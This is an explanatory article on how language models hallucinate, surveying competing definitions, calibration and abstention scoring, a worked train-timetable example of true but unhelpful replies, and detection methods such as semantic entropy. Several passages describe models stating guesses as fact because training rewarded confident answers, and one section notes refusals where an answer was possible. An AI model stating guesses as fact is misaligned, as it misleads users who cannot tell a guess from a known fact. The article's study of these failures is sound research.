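# AI hallucination and outputs that miss what people want: definitions, causes and measurement

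## How language models answer, and two ways an answer can fail

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The most familiar are chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and then generate text themselves. These systems sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which is usually called hallucination. Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a generative model presents as fact, though researchers dispute exactly what counts. A failure that gets less attention is a reply that is fluent and entirely true but of no use to the person who asked.

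In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were false, since his birthday is in autumn. A language model can give different but equally definite answers to the same question because of the way it generates text.

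### From text to assistant

A prompt is the text a user sends, plus any instructions or documents that come with it. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different replies.

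Tokens account for some odd mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as something like D/EEP/SEE/K, not as individual letters.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these systems in stages, the largest of which is pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage of real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) to make that token a little more probable. Developers produce a base model by repeating this over an immense quantity of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of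 specialised chips.

Nothing in this process labels a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, notes that the model gets only examples of fluent language. Base models seldom misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern would let them predict a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues use this contrast to argue statistically that base models will make some errors.

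A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects people's preferences between outputs. For mathematics and computer code, developers can often use an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct. In either case, a high score means that an output looked good to a rater or passed a check, which doesn't guarantee that it will suit a later user.

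Training also ends on a particular date, and the model's weights contain no information about later events. The common remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

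Even when retrieval supplies the right information, the model can still generate something else. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the software retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model still names Freedstadt as the capital and gives a population of two million.

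Reasoning models do more computation before they answer by generating intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, in which they break a problem into steps and compare candidate answers. Bengio and colleagues show the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without this step answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line, claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on a coffee bean. The two explanations were equally fluent. Reasoning also helps models count letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out DEEPSEEK one letter at a time and counted a single D. However, a chain of thought can also be irrelevant or repetitive.

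### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If a model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 80% and about 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are correct, it is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, whose 30% forecasts of rain should be followed by rain about 30% of the time.

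A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. On a test with four options per question, a model that gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated, because it will be right about a quarter of the time, but it does no better than chance. Calibration can also change during training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI results showing that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and they contrast base models with post-trained ones, which may become less well calibrated. These probabilities are internal to the model, so a user who reads that a train arrives at 17:40 doesn't see how probable the model rated that answer.

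Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Whether it is the better choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Without the penalty, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The rule also requires decent calibration, because a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer will never abstain at this threshold.

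OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much abstention can matter. The percentages are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The gap is smaller if one counts only the questions that each model attempted. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on about 54% (26 of 48) and o4-mini on about 76% (75 of 99). Both ways of counting describe the test fairly, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

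### One question, five replies

The discussion so far concerns whether a statement is true and how sure the model is of it. In the following invented example, the needs of the person asking also matter. A woman tells a chatbot that she uses a wheelchair and asks which train will get her to the town of Aldermere before 18:00. Two trains would arrive in time. The 16:42 leaves from platform 2, which has a lift, and arrives at 17:31. The 17:05 leaves from platform 4, which is accessible only by stairs, and arrives on time at 17:50. Aldermere station is step-free.

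| Reply | Does it contain a false claim? | Does it help her? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the 16:42 from platform 2. It arrives at 17:31, with step-free access at both ends." | No | Yes | A good answer |
| "Take the 16:55 from platform 1. It arrives at 17:40." | Yes, there is no such train | No | A false statement |
| "Take the 17:05 from platform 4. It arrives at 17:50." | No | No, she cannot reach the platform | A maladapted output |
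| "The line to Aldermere opened in 1874 to carry slate to the coast." | No | No, it names no train | A maladapted output |
| "I don't know today's timetable." | No, provided the system has no timetable | Only by telling her to look elsewhere | An honest abstention |

The imaginary 16:55 is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and anyone with a timetable could spot it. The problem with the 17:05 is harder to spot because its departure time, platform and arrival time are all correct. It would score the same as the 16:42 on a test that compares statements with the timetable. To see the fault, one has to know something about both the platform and her.

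A maladapted output is fluent and contains no false claim, but doesn't serve the need of the person who asked. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. The history of the line is also a maladapted output, but it does less harm because she can see immediately that it doesn't answer her question and ask again. The 17:05 looks like what she wanted, and she may not discover that it isn't until she reaches the foot of the stairs.

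How much the system is to blame depends partly on the prompt. If she had not mentioned the wheelchair, the 17:05 would still have been the wrong train for her, but the model would have had no way to know, and the most one could expect is a remark about platform access or a clarifying question. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of software developers using AI programming tools, calls a failure to carry out the user's explicit request "instruction misalignment" and a failure to infer what the user meant beyond the literal words "intention misalignment". Suggesting the 17:05 is an example of the second, because the train gets into Aldermere before 18:00, as she asked, but doesn't meet the need she implied by mentioning the wheelchair.

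"I don't know today's timetable" also leaves her without a train, and on a very literal reading of the definition it would count as maladapted. It belongs in a separate category because she learns from it that she still needs an answer, while she has time to ask at the ticket office. But if the system had access to a live timetable and never checked it, the reply would be poor, even if honest. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), which examined real chatbot sessions, counts a refusal as a failure of helpfulness when an answer should have been possible.

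A reply can be both false and poorly suited to the user. If the chatbot recommends a 16:55 from platform 4, no such train exists, and she could not board it if it did. Correcting the time to 17:05 would make the reply true but no more useful to her. (Under the strict definition, only the corrected reply is a maladapted output, because the term excludes replies with a false claim, but the original suited her just as poorly.) The two faults are harder to separate if the chatbot recommends the 17:05 and adds that platform 4 has a lift. The false claim then leads her to a train she cannot board, and correcting it would at least warn her.

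### A failure without a settled name

Researchers have drawn this distinction repeatedly, under different names. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a 2021 scheme in which helpfulness means solving the task a person sets, and honesty means giving accurate information and signalling how confident the answer is. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* similarly classes incorrect information under truthfulness and irrelevant or unfitting information under helpfulness. In two of its cases, the chatbot's advice contained little that was factually wrong but did not suit the user. In one, it recommended education in a field where the user was already competent. In the other, it suggested studying informatics to someone who had explicitly said they had no interest in it.

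*Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) uses the term "user-centric AI misalignment". *LCAM* (Reani and Tian, 2026) instead uses "interactional alignment failures" to mean a poor fit between a system's behaviour and the user's goals, the task and the norms of the setting. It criticises the tendency to group these failures under broad labels like hallucination or poor usability. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not claim to have validated it empirically, but the criticism seems fair because someone who reports the 17:05 as a hallucination will send engineers to check a timetable that is correct.

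"Misalignment", by contrast, is too broad. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* lists hallucination among the main alignment concerns. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), workshop participants kept diaries of "misaligned" interactions with a model and recorded invented content alongside other unmet requirements. Because the word covers both the 16:55 and the 17:05, a reader can't tell from it which of them went wrong.

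Researchers also disagree about how to describe false statements. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as a conflict between the claims in a model's output and a reference, which may be a given document or the world at large. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for errors that a model delivers with confidence, which excludes abstentions and openly hedged answers. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) calls the word a misnomer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) questions whether accuracy is the right test, because a more accurate system may also encourage its users to trust it blindly.

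## Hallucination as conflict with a source or with the world

Many researchers define a hallucination by comparing the output with a reference. The strongest argument for this approach is that anyone with the reference can apply it. Two people with the Aldermere timetable will agree that there is no 16:55 train, without knowing how the model produced that answer or how confident it was.

The approach also helps explain why results from different tests are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". If the developers compared summaries with the original articles, the improvement may not extend to questions the model has to answer from memory, such as a stranger's birthday. Most of the disagreement is over which reference to use, and researchers have changed their answer several times since 2018.

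### From translations to summaries

The term came from computer vision, where it had a positive sense and referred to techniques such as sharpening a low-resolution image or filling in a missing part (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). The negative sense came later. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word for translations that were "completely untethered from the source material".

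Some of these translations appear only after a small change to the input, such as a misspelling or capitalisation error (*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, 2023). Others occur without any such change. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data could produce both fluent text unconnected to the source and repetitive text. Hallucination in translation therefore had a narrow definition, which excluded ordinary mistranslations because they still had some connection to the original.

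In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if even a few words of it lacked support in the document, though they allowed paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. In one example, an article about the London mayoral race mentioned Sadiq Khan as Labour's likely candidate. One system called him a "former London mayor", which was an intrinsic hallucination. Another gave the Conservative candidate the first name Nigel, which was an extrinsic one.

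They tested four AI systems by having them summarize 500 BBC articles in one sentence each. They compared these summaries with the introductory sentence a journalist had written for each article. Three annotators checked every summary, and a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one of the same words.

| Who wrote the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
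| Four AI systems (range) | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

By this rule, the journalists hallucinated about as often as the machines, because they put details they knew in the introduction and didn't repeat them in the rest of the article. One introduction said the mayoral election would take place in 2016. This was true, but it counted as an extrinsic hallucination because the date wasn't in the rest of the article.

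Maynez and colleagues called correct additions "factual hallucinations" and argued that these are acceptable if they lead to a better summary. They found that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so when a system of 2020 added something that the document did not support, the addition was very likely to be false. The same inference was unreliable for the journalists' additions, which the researchers presumed to be true and did not check. It has probably become less reliable for machines as well, since a model with more knowledge of the world can add more correct information. In the study, correct additions were most common in the summaries of a pretrained system.

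Ji and colleagues extended the idea to other tasks, defining hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article gives 2019. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. This boundary differs slightly from that of Maynez and colleagues, who classed "former London mayor" as intrinsic because the words came from the article. By Ji and colleagues' wording it looks extrinsic, because nothing in the article rules out that Khan once held the office.

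The source also varies with the task. It may be a table of scores for a match report, or the conversation so far for a chatbot. Ji and colleagues note that when a system answers questions without any document, researchers mostly treat world knowledge as the source. An unfaithful answer is then hard to distinguish from an untrue one.

### Chatbots with no document to copy

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) responded to this by dividing hallucinations into two new categories. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or make claims that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or the rest of the output.

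| Heading | Subtype | Huang and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | The construction of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris |
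| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A summary places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, when the passage gives the Great Lakes region |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3 |

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, still uses this division and also counts text that contradicts the user's instruction or query as a faithfulness hallucination. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, uses a broader taxonomy that includes outputs that perform the wrong type of task or have the wrong format, length, subject or tone.

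Including failures to follow instructions in the definition covers errors that a detector of false claims would miss. "The capital of France is Paris" is true but useless to someone who wanted a Spanish sentence, so it is a maladapted output. The drawback is that a hallucination no longer has to contain anything false or unsupported. If someone asks for 200 words and gets 300, the answer is a hallucination even if every sentence is correct. A developer could then report a lower hallucination rate by teaching a model to respect word limits, without removing any false statements.

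The wider category still excludes many maladapted outputs. For example, the reply that suggested the 17:05 to Aldermere would probably count as faithful, because it contradicts nothing the woman wrote.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the 2022 survey, object to the other half of the scheme in *HalluLens*. They think Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with factuality. They argue that hallucination should be judged against the information the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. They treat whether the answer is true of the world as a separate question.

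The table below compares how the two schemes classify four answers, the first three from Bang and colleagues and the last from Huang and colleagues. The classifications follow from each group's definitions.

| Answer | True? | Hallucination for Huang and colleagues? | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with training data up to September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics | No, Paris hosted them in 2024 | Yes | No, it matches the training data |
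| A document in the prompt places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris | Yes, of the real Games | Yes | Yes, it contradicts the input |
| The model describes Storyhouse, a non-existent bookshop in Hong Kong | No | Yes | Yes, nothing in the training data supports it |
| The model repeats a common error from its training data, that Edison invented the light bulb | No | Yes | No, it matches the training data |

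Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they have different remedies. Abstaining when uncertain would stop the model from inventing details about Storyhouse, but it would still lack information about the Paris Olympics, which retrieval could supply. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes the same distinction, classing a correct founding date for Google as an intrinsic hallucination if the document in the prompt gives a different year. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the case for treating factuality separately to 2024 work by Augenstein and colleagues.

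However, training data is hard to use as a reference because it is enormous, developers rarely publish it, and it contains plenty of nonsense. Bang and colleagues exempt any claim that some part of the data supports, so by their definition a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a web forum in its training data isn't hallucinating. For their tests, they assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and generate questions from its articles. They also ask about things that don't exist, to see whether the model will decline to answer. These workarounds are sensible, but a model that gets a Wikipedia fact wrong or describes an imaginary bookshop has usually said something false about the world too. The tests therefore mostly catch answers that Huang and colleagues would also call hallucinations, and aren't designed to catch errors like the Tokyo answer, which the two schemes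 classify differently.

### Leaving the reference open

Liu and colleagues don't try to settle which reference is correct. They argue that every definition of hallucination already assumes one, and that researchers should state it. Their scheme has five parts:

1. The reference world, *W*, is whatever settles the truth for the task. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier messages) and rules about which combinations are allowed. In practice, it can be a document, a database or a running computer program.
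2. The view function, *V*, picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input and that the model can see. It may select nothing, as when a chatbot answers from memory.
3. The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source wins when two disagree.
4. Whoever runs the test breaks the output, *y*, into separate claims that a user can observe. The set of claims is *C*(*y*).
5. The truth function, *T*, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the input, the reference world and the conflict policy.

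An output *y* hallucinates with respect to *W* and *P* if and only if at least one of its claims is false, meaning that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for some claim *c* in *C*(*y*), where *x* is the input.

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which whether a reply is a hallucination depends on the policy for which source takes priority. A passage in the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street in London. The user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. If the passage overrides outside knowledge, as it would in most tests of summarisation, the reply is a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. If real-world facts override the passage, the reply is correct.

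If the real world is the reference world, "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" counts as false, which doesn't help someone asking about the stories. A test designer could avoid this by making the stories the reference world.

Their example of a company's earnings is simpler because the source article is the only authority and the model is given all of it. The model's summary reads well but contains two false claims.

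| Claim in the summary | Matching passage in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| TechCorp had third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion | Revenue of $2.1 billion | True |
| TechCorp exceeded analysts' expectations | Analysts expected $2.3 billion, and the company missed the target | False |
| The chief executive praised the company's strong performance | She blamed supply chain disruption for the shortfall | False |

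Either false claim alone would have been enough to count the output as a hallucination. The rule is easy to apply, but a summary with one mistake counts the same as a summary with ten, and a long report has more chances to fail than a short answer. The result also depends on how the tester divides the text into claims. Liu and colleagues accept that this is up to the test's designer, but ask designers to preserve hedges so that "X is likely true" doesn't become "X is true".

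### Agents and images

A fixed list of correct answers would be enough for the earnings summary but not for an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, because what is true changes as it acts. For example, whether an agent in a game can see an object may depend on whether it has opened a door or picked up a lamp.

In Liu and colleagues' example, a user tells a web agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit and tries to. The reference world is the web page's code, which the agent can read, and the policy is that the page overrides the instruction. The claim that a Submit button exists is false, so the agent has hallucinated, even though the user mentioned the button first.

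For a system that describes pictures, the reference is the image. Early tests checked for objects or attributes that didn't match it, such as a dog in the caption of a photograph without one. Liu and colleagues also describe HallusionBench, a 2024 test that separates two causes of error. A model might call a green banana yellow because bananas are usually yellow in its training text, or it might misread a complicated picture. In the banana example, as with the invented capital of Freedonia, what the model learned in training conflicts with the evidence it was given.

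*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) puts the scheme into practice with tests in which software has access to the full state of the reference world, so it can mark answers without human judges. The tests use gridworlds (simple game maps made of squares), chess positions, and long records of commands and results from software jobs on a Linux computer. The conflict policy matters when the researchers plant misleading information. For example, some signposts in the gridworlds contradict what the agent has observed, and the agent is supposed to rely on its own observations.

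GPT-5.5 with reasoning on was the best model overall in all three settings. The table shows the percentage of each type of question that it got wrong in two of those settings.

| What the question requires | Gridworlds | Software jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading something directly visible | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 0.9% |
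| Recognising that the answer can't be determined | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The overall rates are almost the same, but the types of error are very different. In the gridworlds, the model mostly made errors when it had to predict what would happen, such as how fire or flood would spread across the map. In the software jobs, it mostly erred by giving a definite answer when the record didn't contain one. This difference is a good reason to report hallucinations by type. In chess, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when the prompt included a text description of the board with two pieces deliberately swapped, even though most questions also included a correct diagram.

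One reason for caution about the figures is that a language model both wrote the questions about software jobs and rated whether they were answerable. A more fundamental reason is that HalluWorld counts any wrong answer about the reference world as a hallucination, including a wrong prediction of which squares will flood. Many people would call a wrong prediction of this kind a mistake in reasoning.

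### Claims nobody can check

Under this rule, a reply can pass even if it contains an invented claim, as long as that claim is labeled "unknown". Liu and colleagues give this label to Freedonia's supposed population of two million because the retrieved page gives no figure for the fictional country. The reply still counts as a hallucination because it also invents a capital, but it would have passed if it had given only the population. Huang and colleagues would call the population figure a fabrication, and most users would probably agree.

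The same gap appears in summaries. If the reference is the BBC article alone, the date "2016" is unknown and therefore not a hallucination, although Maynez and colleagues' rule counts it as one. A designer can make the scheme match this older rule by treating the article as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false, but then a true date gets the label "false".

Liu and colleagues reply that testers should mark such claims as unknown or ambiguous, and they accept that these claims may need their own rules. HalluWorld in effect has such a rule, since the correct answer to some of its questions is "cannot determine" and a definite answer counts as a hallucination. This resolves the problem when the designers know exactly what the model could see. The rule is much harder to apply to an open question about history or medicine, where nobody has a complete list of what can be known.

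### Who chooses the reference

Someone also has to choose the reference and decide which source wins, and different people may reasonably choose differently. Liu and colleagues agree, but reply that researchers already make these choices without saying so, and that others can at least criticize a stated choice. For open questions, they suggest a limited and dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They acknowledge that this changes the goal from absolute truth to consistency with the chosen source. That seems a reasonable compromise for a test, but it limits what a good score means. A medical chatbot that gives patients bad advice by faithfully repeating an outdated guideline has a hallucination rate of zero by this measure.

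Another objection is that a single definition is unnecessary, because engineers already have separate methods for summaries, factual questions and agents. Liu and colleagues respond that a shared scheme helps predict which methods will transfer. Retrieval changes what the model can see, so it helps when the missing information is a fact in a document. They argue that it does little when the reference is the current state of a running program, or when the model has to infer the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. The scheme also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about the world, since the two tests have different references.

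Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. An agent that correctly identifies both buttons on the payment form but chooses a poor action has made a planning error. If it understands the page but ignores the user's goal, it has failed to follow instructions. They also describe incentive or reward errors, in which a model may be unsure of an answer but states it confidently because its training or prompt encouraged it to.

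Planning errors are fairly easy to separate from hallucinations, because one can compare the agent's stated beliefs with the page and its action with the goal. Reward errors are harder to separate. If a model guesses a birthday because its training rewarded guesses, the user sees a false claim, which counts as a hallucination under the rule, whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues note that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Their rule can therefore identify a false claim but can't show whether the model had the facts wrong or was stating a guess as fact. The remedy depends on which it was. A model that states guesses as facts could learn to express uncertainty. An agent that failed to register a button on the page could learn to do that too, but it still wouldn't be able to make the payment.

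## Hallucination as confident error

Comparing an output with a reference shows whether a claim is false, but not whether the reader had any warning. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells the woman travelling to Aldermere that platform 4 has a lift. She will probably go there. If the chatbot had written "I think platform 4 has a lift, but I'm not sure", the claim would still be false, but she would have a reason to ask someone first. Kim and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so they would apply it only to the first reply. They classify "I don't know" and openly doubtful answers separately as expressed uncertainty.

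### Why confidence might matter

Many definitions require a hallucination to be plausible as well as wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so plausibility in the sense of fluency no longer distinguishes one error from another. Errors still differ in how confidently they are stated, and Kim and colleagues consider confident errors more dangerous because nothing in them prompts the reader to check.

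*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) adds a practical argument against counting every error as a hallucination. Under that definition, a model can only avoid hallucinating on questions it might get wrong by abstaining. It would then withhold many correct answers too, because models are not very good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time still has no basis for choosing which answers to withhold.

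The model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, to see how many correct answers it would have to withhold to reduce its error rate to 5%.

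| AUROC of the confidence score | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Under 5% |

A model can largely avoid this drawback by expressing doubt. It can still give its best guess, which the reader can treat as a hypothesis. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor, who doesn't need to know everything but does need to distinguish a diagnosis from a hunch.

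Under this definition, a model that added "I'm not sure" to every answer would never hallucinate, even if it made as many mistakes as before. Yona and colleagues therefore ask for "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of each answer reflects the model's internal state. The wording should be confident if the model would probably give the same answer when asked again, and doubtful if it would probably give a conflicting one. They think this is achievable in principle because it doesn't require checking whether the answer is true, but they say current models do it poorly.

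A warning that an answer is uncertain helps only if the reader can act on it. If the woman's train leaves in two minutes, a hedged claim about the lift may make her miss it just as a confident one would. But a warning is usually better than none, and a definition of hallucination that ignores warnings treats a hedged error and a confident one as equally bad.

### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues divide errors further by checking whether the model can produce the right answer without any new information. They ask the same question in different words, with different instructions, and with different decoding settings, which control how much chance is involved in picking each token. If the model's first reply is correct, the question needs no error label. Otherwise, it gets one of three:

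- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the correct answer, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once.
- **Confabulation:** every reply is wrong, and none expresses uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means filling gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive anyone.

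The following invented example applies the test to three models. The question is which European country has fado as its national music, and the correct answer is Portugal.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Of which European country is fado the national music?" | Spain | Spain | Spain |
| "Fado is the national music of which country in Europe?" | Portugal | Spain | Italy |
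| The original question, plus "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | Spain | I don't know | Spain |
| Label | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |

The labels are meant to suggest a remedy. Model A can produce the right answer, so a simple change to the prompt or decoding settings might be enough. Model C probably needs outside information or more training, but this is only a presumption, because a model's replies can't confirm that it lacks a fact. Another rewording might have produced "Portugal", which would make the error a semantic illusion. Testing more rewordings can only reclassify confabulations as semantic illusions, never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on what the model can't access.

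They used AI to write 30 paraphrases of each question and checked them for hints. Ten paraphrases were nearly as good as 30, producing labels that matched those from the full set with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases, with little or no randomness in decoding, and that researchers check in their own data whether the labels have settled.

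One weakness is that a single correct reply is enough to label a question a semantic illusion. For the median question with this label, the two models in the study were right on only 17% and 13% of the variants. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would have a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues show that their paraphrases don't make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints, but the models could still have guessed correctly. Requiring several correct replies would be a simple improvement.

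### Few papers use this definition

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers about text-based systems with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicted itself. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Kim and colleagues put HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error, although that paper explicitly separates hallucination from factuality.

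They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. The result is weaker evidence for defining hallucination as confident error than it first appears, because someone can agree that hallucination and uncertainty are different and still think that a hedged falsehood is a hallucination.

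The audit also found that about 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed external knowledge, and that most of these had not tested whether a different prompt or decoding setting would fix the error.

### Detecting errors by disagreement

The idea of asking a model the same question repeatedly is older than this taxonomy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect errors without knowing the right answer. If a model is making something up, it will probably make up something different next time. Their method has four steps:

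1. Sample several answers to the same question. In their main experiments, they used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model makes this judgment.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, *P*(*c*), by adding up the probabilities of its answers. A simpler version uses the share of samples in the group.
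4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*), which is higher when the answers spread over more meanings.

With the simpler version and natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.30.

When the researchers asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, what the stard10 protein does, it gave a different function each time, so the entropy was high. When they asked about fado, it named Portugal every time, so the entropy was low. But the method can group answers wrongly. For the launch date of a television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method treated them as different in meaning and flagged a correct answer.

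Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting errors. Entropy calculated without regard to shared meanings scored 0.691, and a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. The main drawback of semantic entropy is the computation it needs. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the research, estimates this at about ten times the computation needed to answer the question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes an approximation that needs less computation but is less accurate. It uses a simple classifier to estimate the entropy from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

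Farquhar and colleagues call the errors they look for "confabulations", meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. This conflicts with the later taxonomy, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

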